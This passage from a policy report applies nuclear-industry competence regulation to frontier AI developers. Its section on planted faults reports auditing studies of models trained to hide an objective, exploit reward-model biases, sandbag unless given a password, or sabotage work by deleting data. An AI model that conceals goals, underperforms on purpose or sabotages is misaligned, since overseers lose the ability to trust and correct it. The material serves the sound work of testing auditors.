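These changes need an Act of Parliament, but the regulators made smaller ones immediately. For example, a firm can fill an unexpected vacancy with an unapproved stand-in for 12 weeks. It used to need the regulator's decision on a permanent appointment within that time, but now it only has to apply for approval by then. The stand-in must follow the same conduct rules as an approved manager.

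A minority of respondents warned that without advance approval, a group's headquarters could push through an unsuitable candidate. This would be a serious risk at a frontier developer, where a parent company might want a head of safety who causes less delay. An AI regulator would be wrong to start with the lighter version of the regime, at least for the head of safety.

Approval doesn't have to take long. The PRA cut its median decision time from 62 days to 28 in a year. The figure doesn't measure whether the decisions were right, but it suggests that vetting could keep up with changes in a frontier developer's senior people, who change less often than its teams.

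A firm could try to avoid scrutiny by leaving the person with the real power off its list. The PRA therefore has a category for executives elsewhere in a corporate group who have significant influence over the firm, and it can identify them itself if the firm doesn't. An AI regulator would need the same power over executives at parent companies such as Alphabet or SpaceX.

Approving senior managers would be the easiest of the four methods to apply to AI developers, because developers already name responsible officers. But a regulator could approve every senior manager at a company without knowing whether anyone there could find a fault in a model.

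### Observed performance in drills

UK nuclear licensees must rehearse their emergency arrangements, and ONR can specify how often and how extensively. A Western European standard that ONR cites calls for control-room operators to spend at least five days a year in a simulator. Drills can reveal problems that don't show up when people are tested alone, such as two people each assuming the other has raised the alarm.

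ONR describes two ways to design a drill. An event-based drill tests whether the crew can deal with a particular fault, such as a pump losing capacity. A competence-based drill tests whether the crew has the skills needed for many different faults. Event-based drills are easier to mark and rehearse. A frontier developer's next incident may look nothing like its last, so a regulator should probably prefer to test general skills, such as working out what a misbehaving agent has access to.

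Whoever marks the drill should decide beforehand which actions matter most. NRC examiners list the critical tasks in each simulator scenario, but reviewers of 14 operating tests found two cases in which a task met the definition of critical and wasn't on the list. One was isolating a ruptured steam generator. The omission made no difference because the examiners saw nobody get the task wrong.

People can also get better at drills without getting better at the real work. ONR points out that simulator training has limited value if trainees learn to operate the simulator but not the plant. A regulator that ran the same exercise before every release would soon be measuring how well the team remembered the exercise.

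### Finding a planted fault

In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise that comes close to a practical exam for people who audit AI models. One group trained a language model to have an objective and conceal it. Other teams had to work out what the objective was.

The model's hidden objective was to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the 52 false beliefs about these preferences that the trainers gave the model. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. A user might have noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe, but would have had little chance of guessing why it was there.

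Marks and colleagues, who ran the exercise, reported in 2025 that three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internal workings and analysing its training data. Success depended heavily on having samples of that data, and the team without them failed.

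The fourth team may have been just as skilled as the others. A regulator who wanted to compare teams would have to give them all the same access, preferably the access a developer's own team normally has. Otherwise the test would partly measure what the teams were allowed to see.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder exercise, which tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were normal, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

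A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training any of them. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example was enough to make it perform at its full ability, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the training sometimes improved normal models too, so it didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. The team's final score was two out of five.

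This result does not show that the blue team was incompetent, because nobody may have been able to pass. After the exercise, both teams re-examined the models, now knowing the answers, and tried other methods. They found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with those either.

Five models are also too few to judge a team. A team that tossed a coin for each model would get three or more right half the time. It would get all five right once in 32 attempts, which is uncomfortably often for a test that might decide whether a company gets a licence. With ten models, its chance of a perfect score would fall to one in 1,024.

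A regulator should therefore use more models and give the same set to several teams. If four teams find most of the faults and a fifth, with the same access and time, finds none, the fifth team probably has a problem. If all five fail, the regulator has learned that current methods can't find this kind of fault, which matters more than any team's score.

The regulator should also keep the normal models in the set. The 2025 exercise with the hidden objective included none, so it didn't test whether teams would raise false alarms. A safety team that flags every model is useless, and its colleagues will soon stop listening to it.

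### Skill and tools

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that an AI agent uncovered the hidden goal in a challenge that researchers had earlier set for human teams. A team that passes such a test today may therefore have good people, good software or both.

The regulator can let the team use the software, since the team will use it in its real work, but it should find out whether the people can tell when the software is wrong. It could give them one automated audit report that confidently labels a normal model as faulty and another that clears a faulty model, then see whether they check the evidence. If they approve both reports, they are not catching the software's mistakes.

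Regulators can already practise on the 56 models released with *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, and asking about the behaviour directly doesn't reveal it. Developers can download the models too, so a regulator would have to make new ones for a real examination.

Auditors found a model's hidden behaviours more easily when its trainers had planted them using synthetic documents rather than examples of the behaviour. A developer that set its own test could therefore pick the easier kind of model and report an impressive score.

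### What a pass leaves out

An exercise with planted faults tests whether a team's members can find a fault, but not whether they would report one when they had a reason to keep quiet. They succeed in the exercise by reporting what they find, whereas reporting a real fault may delay a launch, annoy the chief executive and cost the company a great deal of money.

A regulator could get closer to real conditions by hiding a faulty model among the versions a team is checking for an actual release, with the deadline still in force. Only a few people at the company would know. The regulator would watch how long the team took to find the fault, whether the warning reached the person who decides on the release, and in what form. If the team reported that "this model hides its abilities" but the decision-maker heard only that "some results need further analysis", the regulator would have found a problem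 that the laboratory version of the test can't reveal. The method would be unpopular, and staff might start to dismiss real faults as tests, so the regulator should use it rarely.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, and note that a model that came to underperform without such training might be easier or harder to catch. The auditors also know that there may be something to find, whereas in routine work the hard part may be becoming suspicious at all.

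Finally, the test covers only people who audit models. A developer also needs people who can secure its computers, respond to incidents and judge biological risks. These people would need other tests, and drills would suit many of them better.

### Who could set the test

Setting a test with a planted fault takes less expertise than passing it. The setters already know what the fault is, so a regulator can mark the result without being a better auditor than the people it is examining. Judging their competence in an interview would be much harder. The regulator still needs expertise to decide which faults are worth testing for, and many of the people who know enough to plant a convincing fault work for the companies that would be tested.

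The sandbagging exercise suggests that a government body can do much of the work of running such a test. Ten of the thirteen people who wrote it up were from the UK AI Security Institute, two were from FAR.AI and one was from Anthropic. They built their sandbagging models from Llama 3.3, which is openly available, so no developer had to share its secrets. The drawback is that a team's tools may work better on its own company's models than on someone else's.

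Developers can also build realistic tests for themselves. In a 2026 exercise, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data. It mixed them with two normal models, and a human auditor working with an automated one ran a lighter version of the company's usual pre-release audit on all five. This design is good because it tests the company's actual procedure. However, the company chose the sabotaging models itself and had not trained them to hide what they were doing. A regulator would want the test to include some models trained to do so.

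The best arrangement may resemble the one for American reactor operators. Developers could lend staff to help build faulty models, including models for testing their competitors. Those staff would sign an agreement not to discuss the faults or coach the teams being tested. They might be tempted to make a rival's test impossible, so the regulator should first try each model on an independent team and then decide which company gets which models.

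## How can a regulator tell whether a company understands the work it buys in?

A safety team that can find a planted fault may still depend on work it didn't do. An outside firm may have tested the model, a supplier may have collected the training data, and another company may own the computers. To be an intelligent customer, the developer needs someone who would notice if one of these companies made a mistake.

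A company can be an intelligent customer for work it couldn't do itself. ONR gives the example of a licensee that hires a contractor to prepare a safety case. The licensee's staff may not know enough to carry out the detailed analysis, but they must be able to tell whether the contractor used a suitable method and the right data, understand the limits of the results, and challenge them.

### ONR's seven principles

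ONR's guidance on contractors, revised in July 2024, has seven principles. In shortened form, a licensee should:

1. keep a core safety capability, so that it always controls and oversees nuclear safety
2. stay accountable for all its work, including work that contractors do
3. have a policy on which work to do itself and which to buy, and consider safety in that policy
4. keep intelligent-customer capability for all contracted work that may affect nuclear safety, and show it on the nuclear baseline
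5. give such work only to contractors with the competence, resources and management to do it
6. make sure that contractors' staff understand how their work affects nuclear safety
7. check that the work meets the required standard in practice.

Any purchasing department would recognise the rules about choosing good suppliers and checking what they deliver, but the rules about the buyer's own knowledge are less familiar.

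The core safety capability includes people who understand the plant's design and safety case, people who can operate the plant, and managers. ONR considers direct employment the most secure way to keep them, but it accepts people on loan from a parent company, provided they can't all go back at once. It also accepts "embedded" contractors, who work as part of the company and need no more supervision than an employee. An embedded contractor may act as the intelligent customer, but an inspector should then check that the contractor isn't judging work by the firm that pays them.

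The company that designed a new reactor never counts as part of this capability, however long it stays involved. At the start of a project, the designer knows far more about the plant than the licensee does. ONR therefore expects the licensee to have a plan for bringing that knowledge in-house as the project moves from design to operation.

Under the third principle, a company should have what ONR calls a "make or buy" policy. Cost may influence the choice between doing work in-house and contracting it out, but it must not outweigh safety. The policy should also cover what happens if a contractor leaves, especially one whose skills are scarce or who knows the site unusually well. At an established company, the use of contractors may have grown one contract at a time without anyone deciding how far it should go. Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* reports that British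 Energy had to write such a policy after its audit.

ONR calls the licensee's board the "ultimate" intelligent customer. Directors should be responsible for the make-or-buy policy, monitor contractors' performance, and have enough training to do both. Sizewell C, for example, neglected this training for the director in charge of its intelligent-customer policy.

### The practical test

A company could copy the seven principles into a policy without following any of them. ONR's inspectors therefore choose some contracted work and ask the licensee to explain it:

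- Why did you need outside help?
- How does this work affect the safety case?
- How did you decide what to ask for?
- How did you judge the bids, and why did you choose this contractor?
- How did you monitor the work, and how did you know that was enough?
- Why did you accept the result?

The licensee's own staff must also be able to take the lead in presenting the safety argument to the regulator. If they keep turning to the consultant for answers, they are relying on the consultant's understanding of the plant rather than their own.

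The test is hard to prepare for if the inspector picks the contract, because the answers depend on decisions made months earlier. Emails, meeting notes and drafts sent back for correction can confirm those answers. The main weakness is that a fluent manager may make a bad decision sound reasonable. Inspectors also look for poor work by contractors and ask whether the licensee identified it. A licensee that found the fault itself and sent the work back has much better evidence that it understands the work than one that learned of the fault from the regulator.

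Poor answers about monitoring deserve particular attention. *Safety-Related Contractor Activities at Nuclear Power Plants* (Chockie, 2005), a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, reviewed incidents and accidents involving contractors. The most common contributing factor was that licensees had not supervised the work properly. They generally had written procedures but had not put them into effect. Chockie also warned that a licensee that can't judge the safety significance of a job may unintentionally delegate responsibility for safety.

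### Dounreay

The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), a public body, ran the Dounreay nuclear site in the north of Scotland, once the centre of British research on fast-breeder reactors. By the late 1990s its main task was to decommission the site. In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable, and the fuel cycle area, which handled some of the site's most dangerous materials, lost power for 16 hours.

HSE, whose Nuclear Installations Inspectorate regulated nuclear sites before ONR existed, already knew that the area had problems. It had completed a highly critical internal study in 1997, which, according to Nuclear Engineering International, warned that the hazard of criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction, was "not being afforded the respect it deserves". HSE published the study only in June 1998 because, it said, UKAEA had regarded some of the matters it affected as commercially confidential.

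The government announced a full audit of safety management on 15 May. The terms of reference, set out in Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, began with "the effects of contractorisation". According to *N-plant criticised in report* (Mowat, 1998), the audit team had 14 inspectors and senior officials from the nuclear inspectorate and one from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency.

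The auditors found "many chronic safety problems" but no acute ones, and the chief inspector declared the site safe at the time. They thought four years of organisational changes had "so weakened the management and technical base" that UKAEA was badly placed to decommission the site. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* reports that UKAEA was "over-dependent" on contractors for key functions. Managers had also accepted standards that the rest of the nuclear industry would have rejected, and staff said senior managers rarely walked round the plant.

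Nuclear Engineering International lists the changes as more contract staff, fewer experienced workers and blurred responsibilities for health and safety. Each makes the others worse. When experienced employees leave, a company needs more contractors and has fewer people who can judge their work. The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* reports that the auditors suspected UKAEA had been "operating plants without clear knowledge of some of the risks". A company that lacks this knowledge could not reliably tell a contractor what to look for.

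Contracting out can't explain everything the auditors found. One reactor had been shut since 1977 but still held about 1,000 fuel elements, some of them jammed, and there had been almost no work on it for ten years. That neglect began well before the reorganisations. The auditors' terms of reference also required them to look for harm from contracting, which may have made them quicker to blame it.

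The audit made 143 recommendations. UKAEA published an action plan in November 1998, according to Hansard, and accepted that it needed a "culture change". By September 2000 it had closed nine recommendations and completed work on another 20, which were under review. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 51 more, mainly about management and safety culture, were expected to be closed or under review soon. UKAEA had closed 89 by 2001 and the rest by April 2008, when a new company received the site licence, according to HSE's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site*.

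Ten years overstates how long it takes to rebuild an organisation, because many of the recommendations that took longest to carry out concerned radioactive waste and decommissioning. But in 2000, two years after the audit, UKAEA had still not completed most of the recommended changes to its management, even with ministers and regulators watching. A company that cuts its experts to save money therefore can't count on getting the capability back within a year.

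### Olkiluoto 3

TVO, a Finnish power company, already ran two reactors well when it ordered a third, Olkiluoto 3. It signed a turnkey contract with a consortium of France's Areva and Germany's Siemens, which would deliver the plant ready to run. TVO held the licence and remained responsible for nuclear safety. Finland had not built a reactor for about thirty years, and Olkiluoto 3 was the first of a new design.

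Around 2,000 subcontractors eventually took part, and their workers spoke about 20 languages. *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks* describes what went wrong. Oedewald and Reiman, two of the study's researchers, had experience of investigations and inspections at the site. While workers were pouring the concrete base slab, somebody changed the mixture from the one specified. TVO did not tell STUK, the Finnish regulator, until about half a year later.

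The concrete was still good enough, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but the investigation stopped work for eight weeks. In a separate case, four of the five forgings for the pressuriser, which controls the pressure of the cooling water, had to be remade because a propeller in the factory's cooling pond hadn't been working. TVO, Areva and STUK had all surveyed the factory and missed the fault.

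STUK spent four months in 2006 investigating how safety requirements passed from TVO to the consortium and on to the subcontractors. It found that Areva had often accepted the lowest bid, and that those bids often came from firms with no nuclear experience. These firms needed close supervision but didn't get it. The chain of command was also too long, and managers in the middle had no authority to step in immediately when they saw poor work. STUK recommended putting one manager in charge of each piece of work, with the power to give subcontractors binding orders. It also admitted that it had no systematic way to analyse the faults its inspectors found.

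Many subcontractors thought of Olkiluoto as an ordinary building site. Most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work. Managers told the investigators that welders and fitters didn't need to know much about nuclear safety because they were skilled professionals who would follow the instructions. Within a couple of months of construction starting, inspectors had recorded hundreds of departures from the requirements.

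More faults followed in 2007, when subcontractors used improper methods to repair welds in the steel liner of the reactor containment. Oedewald and colleagues then studied how TVO and the consortium explained their requirements. They found plenty of documents listing materials, methods and tolerances, but few that gave the reasons. Some foremen couldn't say what might happen to the plant if their work was faulty. They all agreed that they should report possible safety issues, but a foreman who doesn't know what a part is for may not recognise one.

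UKAEA had run down an organisation that once understood the work. TVO, by contrast, had bought a whole power station through a contractor, and several companies separated it from the people pouring the concrete. The contractor also had a gap in its understanding. Laaksonen (2011), in slides for STUK, notes that it wasn't used to a regulator that examines the design of important parts before allowing them to be manufactured.

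None of these faults caused a nuclear accident, and inspectors found many of them years before there was fuel on the site. The harm was mostly delay, and subcontractors did not cause all of it. TVO's project manager also blamed the supplier for underestimating the work of detailed design.

Olkiluoto 3 shows that the practical test should extend beyond head office. TVO's engineers may have been able to explain why the concrete had to contain a certain amount of water, but the people mixing it needed to know too. An assessor could follow one safety requirement down the supply chain, asking people at each level what it is for. *SafePhase* (2015), the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's study of large nuclear projects, supports this approach. It found that subcontractors' understanding of how their work matters to safety affects how they treat departures from the plan.

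### What frontier developers buy in

A frontier developer may buy evaluations, data work, computing and security, and it needs someone on staff who can judge each of them.

| Purchase | What someone at the developer must be able to judge | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Whether the tests were hard enough, and whether the firm tested the version the company will release | Test plan, raw results, points the developer challenged |
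| Data work, such as writing and rating examples for training | Whether the instructions would produce the intended behaviour, and whether workers followed them | Instructions, samples that staff rated again, rejected batches |
| Computing | Who can reach the model, and how quickly the supplier can stop a job | Contract, access records, a timed test |
| Security | Whether the testers attacked the systems that matter most | Scope of the work, faults found, dates of repairs |

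Most of this evidence should already exist in contracts, emails and task-tracking software. Computing is the most likely exception, because a large cloud company with thousands of customers may refuse to show one of them how it controls its own staff's access. ONR would expect a nuclear licensee to justify depending on such a supplier and to have a plan in case the arrangement ended. A regulator could demand the same of a developer, although moving a large training run to another supplier would be slow and expensive.

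Data work has the same weakness as the building site at Olkiluoto, because a developer may hire a firm that hires the people who rate the model's answers. If the instructions tell raters to mark down answers that include detailed laboratory steps, a rater who doesn't know the reason might approve the same steps inside a short story. An assessor could check whether raters understand the rule by asking a few of them what it is for.

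Some of the evidence a regulator would need about bought-in evaluations doesn't exist yet. ONR expects an intelligent customer to "understand and set suitable standards", but AI testing has no settled standard, which also makes staffing hard to judge. A developer therefore has to choose a standard, explain the choice and admit what the tests might miss.

The pace of AI development causes fewer problems here than for staffing or training records. The practical test covers one finished job, so it works as well for a four-day contract as for a longer one. However, the person who accepted the work may have changed teams or left by the time of the assessment, so the developer should require whoever accepts work to record their reasons at the time.

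### Work done by AI models

AI models now write most of the code at the leading developers. That code can include the systems that test, monitor and shut down models. A regulator has the same reason to ask whether somebody at the company understands this code as it would if the company had bought it from a supplier.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. Most participants (82%) reported spending less time writing code, and the focus of their work moved from creating to checking. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a similar shift in security, which developers used to think about while writing code and now tend to leave until the review. A poor review therefore does more damage than it used to.

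People's accounts of their own checking are reassuring. In a survey in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% said they always or often verified AI-generated code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review changes written by people and by AI. When doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

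Records of what people do are less reassuring. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written changes received no review. When people were involved, they were often steering the AI agent instead of checking its code independently. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports that developers recognise the risks of AI-written code but don't consistently check it more carefully.

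Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, and varied whether the label named a human or an AI as its author. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Giving reviewers smaller and simpler changes may therefore help more than asking them to be more suspicious of AI.

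Checking is also useless if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to do it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that, among the 52 participants, those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and weren't significantly faster at the task. They were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, which are the skills a reviewer needs.

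How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The researchers didn't assign these habits, though, so the people who delegated may already have been weaker or less interested.

A second experiment tested whether people could maintain what they had built. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarises work by Sankaranarayanan (2026), in which one group used AI freely and another used it with structured support. Both groups were equally productive at first. When they later had to maintain code without AI, 77% of the first group failed, compared with 39% of the second.

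These experiments suggest a risk for people who are still learning. They don't show that an expert who wrote code for fifteen years loses the ability to judge it, and none of them tested staff at frontier developers. But a company that hires junior engineers and lets AI write all their code may have trouble training new experts. It could eventually run short of experienced people, as Dounreay did through reorganisation.

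### Where the analogy with contractors fails

According to ONR, contractors share legal accountability for the safety of their work on a nuclear site. Contractors who work badly can also lose their business, and employees can lose their jobs. An AI model has no legal duties and faces no comparable penalty, so all the responsibility stays with the company and the people who use the model. This already seems to trouble reviewers. Rahman and colleagues found that 29.3% of them would pause the review of an AI-written change because nobody clearly owned it, about twice the share for human-written changes.

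The rules for choosing suppliers don't fit AI models well either. A licensee can examine a firm's staff and past work. A developer can likewise examine a model's record on similar tasks, but may replace that version next month. A human engineer may remember why she chose one design over another, but a model asked about old code may simply read the code and produce a plausible reason, which isn't evidence of why the model made the choice.

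ONR lets embedded contractors, who work inside a company under its rules, operate with no more supervision than employees once they have passed the company's competence checks. These contractors may seem a closer match for a model, but supervising a model that lightly would be rash because thousands of copies can make the same mistake at once.

The principles about the buyer still apply when a model does the work, because they concern what the company's own people know. Without having to settle what kind of worker a model is, a regulator can ask who decided to give it a task, what they asked for, how they checked the result and why they accepted it.

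For each system that safety depends on, such as the one that stops a training run, a regulator could ask that a named person be able to explain what it must do, how it could fail and what evidence shows that it works. That person wouldn't need to have read all the code, just as ONR doesn't require an intelligent customer to be able to repeat a contractor's analysis. A developer could fairly object to a stricter requirement, on the grounds that nobody understands every line of a large program and that automated tests are better evidence than an engineer's opinion. But test results are weaker evidence if the same model wrote both the code and the tests, because one misunderstanding could appear in both.

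An assessor could choose an AI-written change from three months ago and give the practical test to the engineer who approved it. The engineer could then take a planted-fault test on a copy of the system, first without AI and then with it.

The order of the work matters too. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI-drafted safety analysis spend most of their effort checking what it contains and too little looking for what it left out. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort, but did not measure it. Even without a measurement, the remedy is easy enough to adopt. Engineers can list the hazards themselves before they see the AI's list, and then combine the two. A regulator could check the dates on the files to see which list came first.

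### An outside evaluation put through the test

In an invented example, a developer hires a firm to test whether its new model can break into company networks. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if the model can do this "reliably". The firm has the model make 60 attempts, ten on each of six simulated networks, and three succeed. The firm reports a success rate of 5% and calls the risk low. The developer accepts the report and releases the model.

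An assessor picks this contract and questions the head of testing.

| Question | Answer | What the assessor makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you need outside help? | Our team had no time before the release | Reasonable, but the assessor should ask who had time to read the report |
| How does the work affect your safety argument? | It shows that the model can't break in reliably | Nobody has defined "reliably" |
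| How did you decide what to ask for? | The firm suggested its standard six networks | Nobody compared them with the networks that attackers are likely to target |
| Why this firm? | It tested our last two models and was quick | Speed is no evidence of skill |
| How did you monitor the work? | We had a weekly call | The firm tested a version three weeks older than the one released, and nobody asked what had changed |
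| Why did you accept the result? | 5% is low | See below |

The assessor then sees in the appendix that all three successes were on the same network, where the model made ten attempts. It failed in all 50 attempts elsewhere. If each attempt on that network has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. That is probably reliable enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

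Ten attempts are too few to estimate the figure precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The more important questions are why that network was easier and how many real companies have one like it. The head of testing hasn't noticed the pattern and offers to ask the firm.

The developer fails the test because nobody there could tell whether the report supported the release. The assessor can't conclude from this that the model is dangerous or that the firm did bad work. The firm printed the results for each network, and it may have had a good reason for its rating.

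Another developer could pass with the same report. Its head of testing might have spotted the three successes, asked for the logs, and found an old password in a shared file on the network. She might then have paid for 30 more attempts on the final version, some with the password removed, and explained the results to the assessor without the firm present. Her emails to the firm from before the release would support her account.

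The assessor should also ask a director what the report left untested. She should know that the firm tested an older version of the model, but she doesn't need to know the arithmetic. The assessor could then repeat the exercise on two or three other purchases, including one the developer considers routine.

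## How can a regulator judge a reorganisation before it does harm?

A developer could have enough competent people who understand the work it buys in, then lose that capability a month later by reorganising. If it merged its testing team into another department and the head of testing left, there might be nobody to question the next outside report. Management of change is supposed to prevent this by requiring the company to put protections in place before it moves anyone.

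Waiting to see what happens is risky because the harm can take a long time to appear. A team that loses a third of its staff may keep up for months by working late and skipping training. By the time the team starts to miss faults in its reviews, the people who left have other jobs.

### How a proposed change goes through the process

Suppose a nuclear site employs six specialists in preventing accidental chain reactions. Managers want to close the specialists' office and use a headquarters team of four that also serves other sites.

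The company first screens the change by putting it into one of the four categories according to the harm it could do if it went wrong. If a change falls between two categories, ONR expects the company to choose the higher one, and someone independent should check the choice. Closing the office would probably be in Category 2, which includes a significant cut to a team with a safety role.

The category decides how much say ONR has:

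| Category | What the company must do before it goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | Get ONR's formal agreement |
| 2 | Write to ONR at least 20 working days ahead, and wait for its agreement if ONR decides to review the change |
| 3 | Assess the change in writing and enter it in a register, where ONR may find it and ask to review it |
| 4 | Enter the change in the register |

These rules are part of each company's own arrangements. If they fail, ONR can still halt a change under Licence Condition 36.

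The company then writes a justification, with the reasons for the change, a risk assessment and a plan. The risk assessment has to cover the move itself as well as the result. For example, the four people at headquarters might never learn the site well enough, or three of the six specialists might find new jobs before they had handed over their work. ONR thinks companies often can't assess this properly without consulting the staff affected, who know things about their jobs that nobody else does. Consulting them can be awkward, because the company is asking them to help plan the loss of their own posts.

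Someone who understands the full implications then has to challenge and approve the case. For a Category 2 change this is usually a senior person, and the licensee may also need advice from its nuclear safety committee. ONR expects the people who run the process, however senior, to have specific training in it.

The plan lists conditions, which the industry calls enablers, that the company must meet before anyone leaves. In this example, two members of the headquarters team might have to spend six months at the site and pass an assessment. A competent person authorises the first departure only after checking that they have done so.

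After that, managers watch for early signs of trouble, such as rising overtime or a growing maintenance backlog, because accident rates would change too late to be much use. If the change could do a lot of harm, the company may keep it reversible for a while, perhaps by leaving two of the old posts open. A later review checks whether the change went as planned and achieved its purpose.

### How companies get round it

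ONR's inspectors look for "salami slicing", which means splitting a large change into small ones that get less scrutiny. For example, a manager who wants to cut a safety team from 20 people to 12 would have to justify a 40% reduction, probably in Category 2. If she instead proposed four separate cuts of two people, each would look like a small reduction in team size, which is one of ONR's examples of Category 3. ONR would then hear about each cut only if an inspector noticed it in the register.

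The same cuts can happen without any plan to deceive. Four managers might each remove two people over a couple of years, for good reasons, without thinking about the total. ONR therefore wants senior managers to review the combined effect of all changes, including minor ones.

Splitting up a big reorganisation can also be sensible, because each part can go to a manager who knows it well. But this is risky because the parts depend on each other. One manager may assume that the records team will keep the training files up to date, while another is abolishing that team. For large changes, ONR wants an overarching proposal that sets out the combined risks and how the parts interact. This proposal doesn't authorise anything by itself, and each part still needs its own assessment.

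A manager could also avoid the process by leaving a post empty. Replacing one qualified person with another isn't normally an organisational change, so the post could stay vacant for a year without any proposal to abolish it. ONR suggests putting long-standing vacancies through the process too.

A company can also fill in every form correctly and then weaken the conditions. This happened at British Energy.

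### The British Energy audit

British Energy took over Britain's eight newest nuclear power stations when the government privatised them in 1996. Two subsidiaries held the licences, Nuclear Electric in England and Scottish Nuclear in Scotland (both renamed in January 1999). Both soon began cutting staff systematically. Nuclear Electric's slogan was "doing less, with less", meaning that it would reduce work as well as staff.

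The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate examined how the companies managed the cuts in 1997 and early 1998. The companies amended their process in response, and inspectors found it generally acceptable. The inspectors believed it would leave enough staff if the companies applied it rigorously, and they planned to return later in 1998 to check.

Before they could, British Energy proposed combining the two subsidiaries into a single licensee, and wanted to merge their technical teams on 1 January 1999. Late in the discussions it disclosed that a single licence had become commercially unattractive and might take years, but it still wanted to merge the teams. The inspectorate allowed it to merge the boards and some functions unrelated to safety, but delayed the rest until it had done an audit.

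Inspectors had already found that the companies were delivering safety modifications late and that some of their safety reviews and technical advice were poor. The inspectorate had followed up each problem separately until there were so many that it suspected a common cause.

The full audit report is available because the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, filed it with the US nuclear regulator. At the time, a company half-owned by British Energy was buying American reactors. The group also filed a leaked draft and complained that the final version left out much of the inspectors' reasoning.

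A core team of ten inspectors and a leader visited the companies' headquarters in March and April 1999, and some of their main contractors in May. They interviewed more than 250 people in confidence, including everyone at some levels of the companies, and checked what they heard against documents. They concentrated on the effects of the cuts rather than the process for managing them, which had been the focus of the earlier inspections.

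At Nuclear Electric, people left even though the amount of work had not fallen. The company filled the gaps with contractors, including some staff it had recently let go, and the remaining employees had to supervise them as well as do their own work. Scottish Nuclear did better because it kept people in post until their planned work had gone, as its process required. But it badly underestimated the amount of unplanned work, so some of its staff were overloaded too. A company can therefore follow its process and still cut too many staff if its forecast is wrong.

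Neither company knew how many hours its people worked. Some were doing a lot of overtime, paid and unpaid, and under-reporting it. A manager who checked the official figures before approving another cut would have overestimated how much slack there was.

Nuclear Electric had also never defined the minimum set of skills it had to keep, so nobody could say when the cuts should stop. It relied on a single expert in each of several nuclear specialisms, and some experts had already left. Scottish Nuclear had made a better start by keeping a register of qualified people, but it listed only contractors for some subjects and nobody for at least one.

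The change process should have prevented much of this, but managers had replaced its preconditions with open-ended promises. A requirement to provide a trained replacement before someone left became "provide training", with no deadline. Measures intended for exceptional cases, such as filling a gap with a contractor, became normal. Managers had signed some approvals after the person had left.

The inspectors checked only a small sample of records, so they couldn't say how common the late signatures were. But in interviews they found the same relaxed conditions at both companies. These problems weren't caused by a lack of concern for safety. Directors knew that cuts had caused trouble at nuclear companies elsewhere, some managers had won smaller cuts for their teams, and staff gave examples of profitable work that the companies had delayed to finish safety projects. The inspectors concluded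 that the stations were safe for now and that the danger was in the medium to long term.

The inspectorate required the companies to stop their planned cuts until they could show that their workload forecasts were reliable and their change process would not harm safety. It made 103 recommendations, some as specific as reviewing a decision to abolish the post of company fire safety officer.

Licence Condition 36 came into force after the audit but before its publication on 27 January 2000 (Hansard, 2000). The audit was one reason for the condition. Another, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, was a general trend towards smaller workforces and more contractors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the inspectorate had also written to British Nuclear Fuels, the state-owned fuel company, with concerns about its reorganisation and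 job cuts.

Stopping the cuts made it hard for the companies to prove that their new change process worked, because they could do so only by using it on real changes. A later progress report, covered by Nuclear Engineering International, describes a possible solution, which was to let most changes go ahead and hold back only those that cut staff in safety-related work. By then the inspectorate had closed six of the 103 recommendations, and the companies had yet to send it initial proposals on 30. It thought this pace slow but reasonable, and did not expect to close all the recommendations much before the end of 2002.

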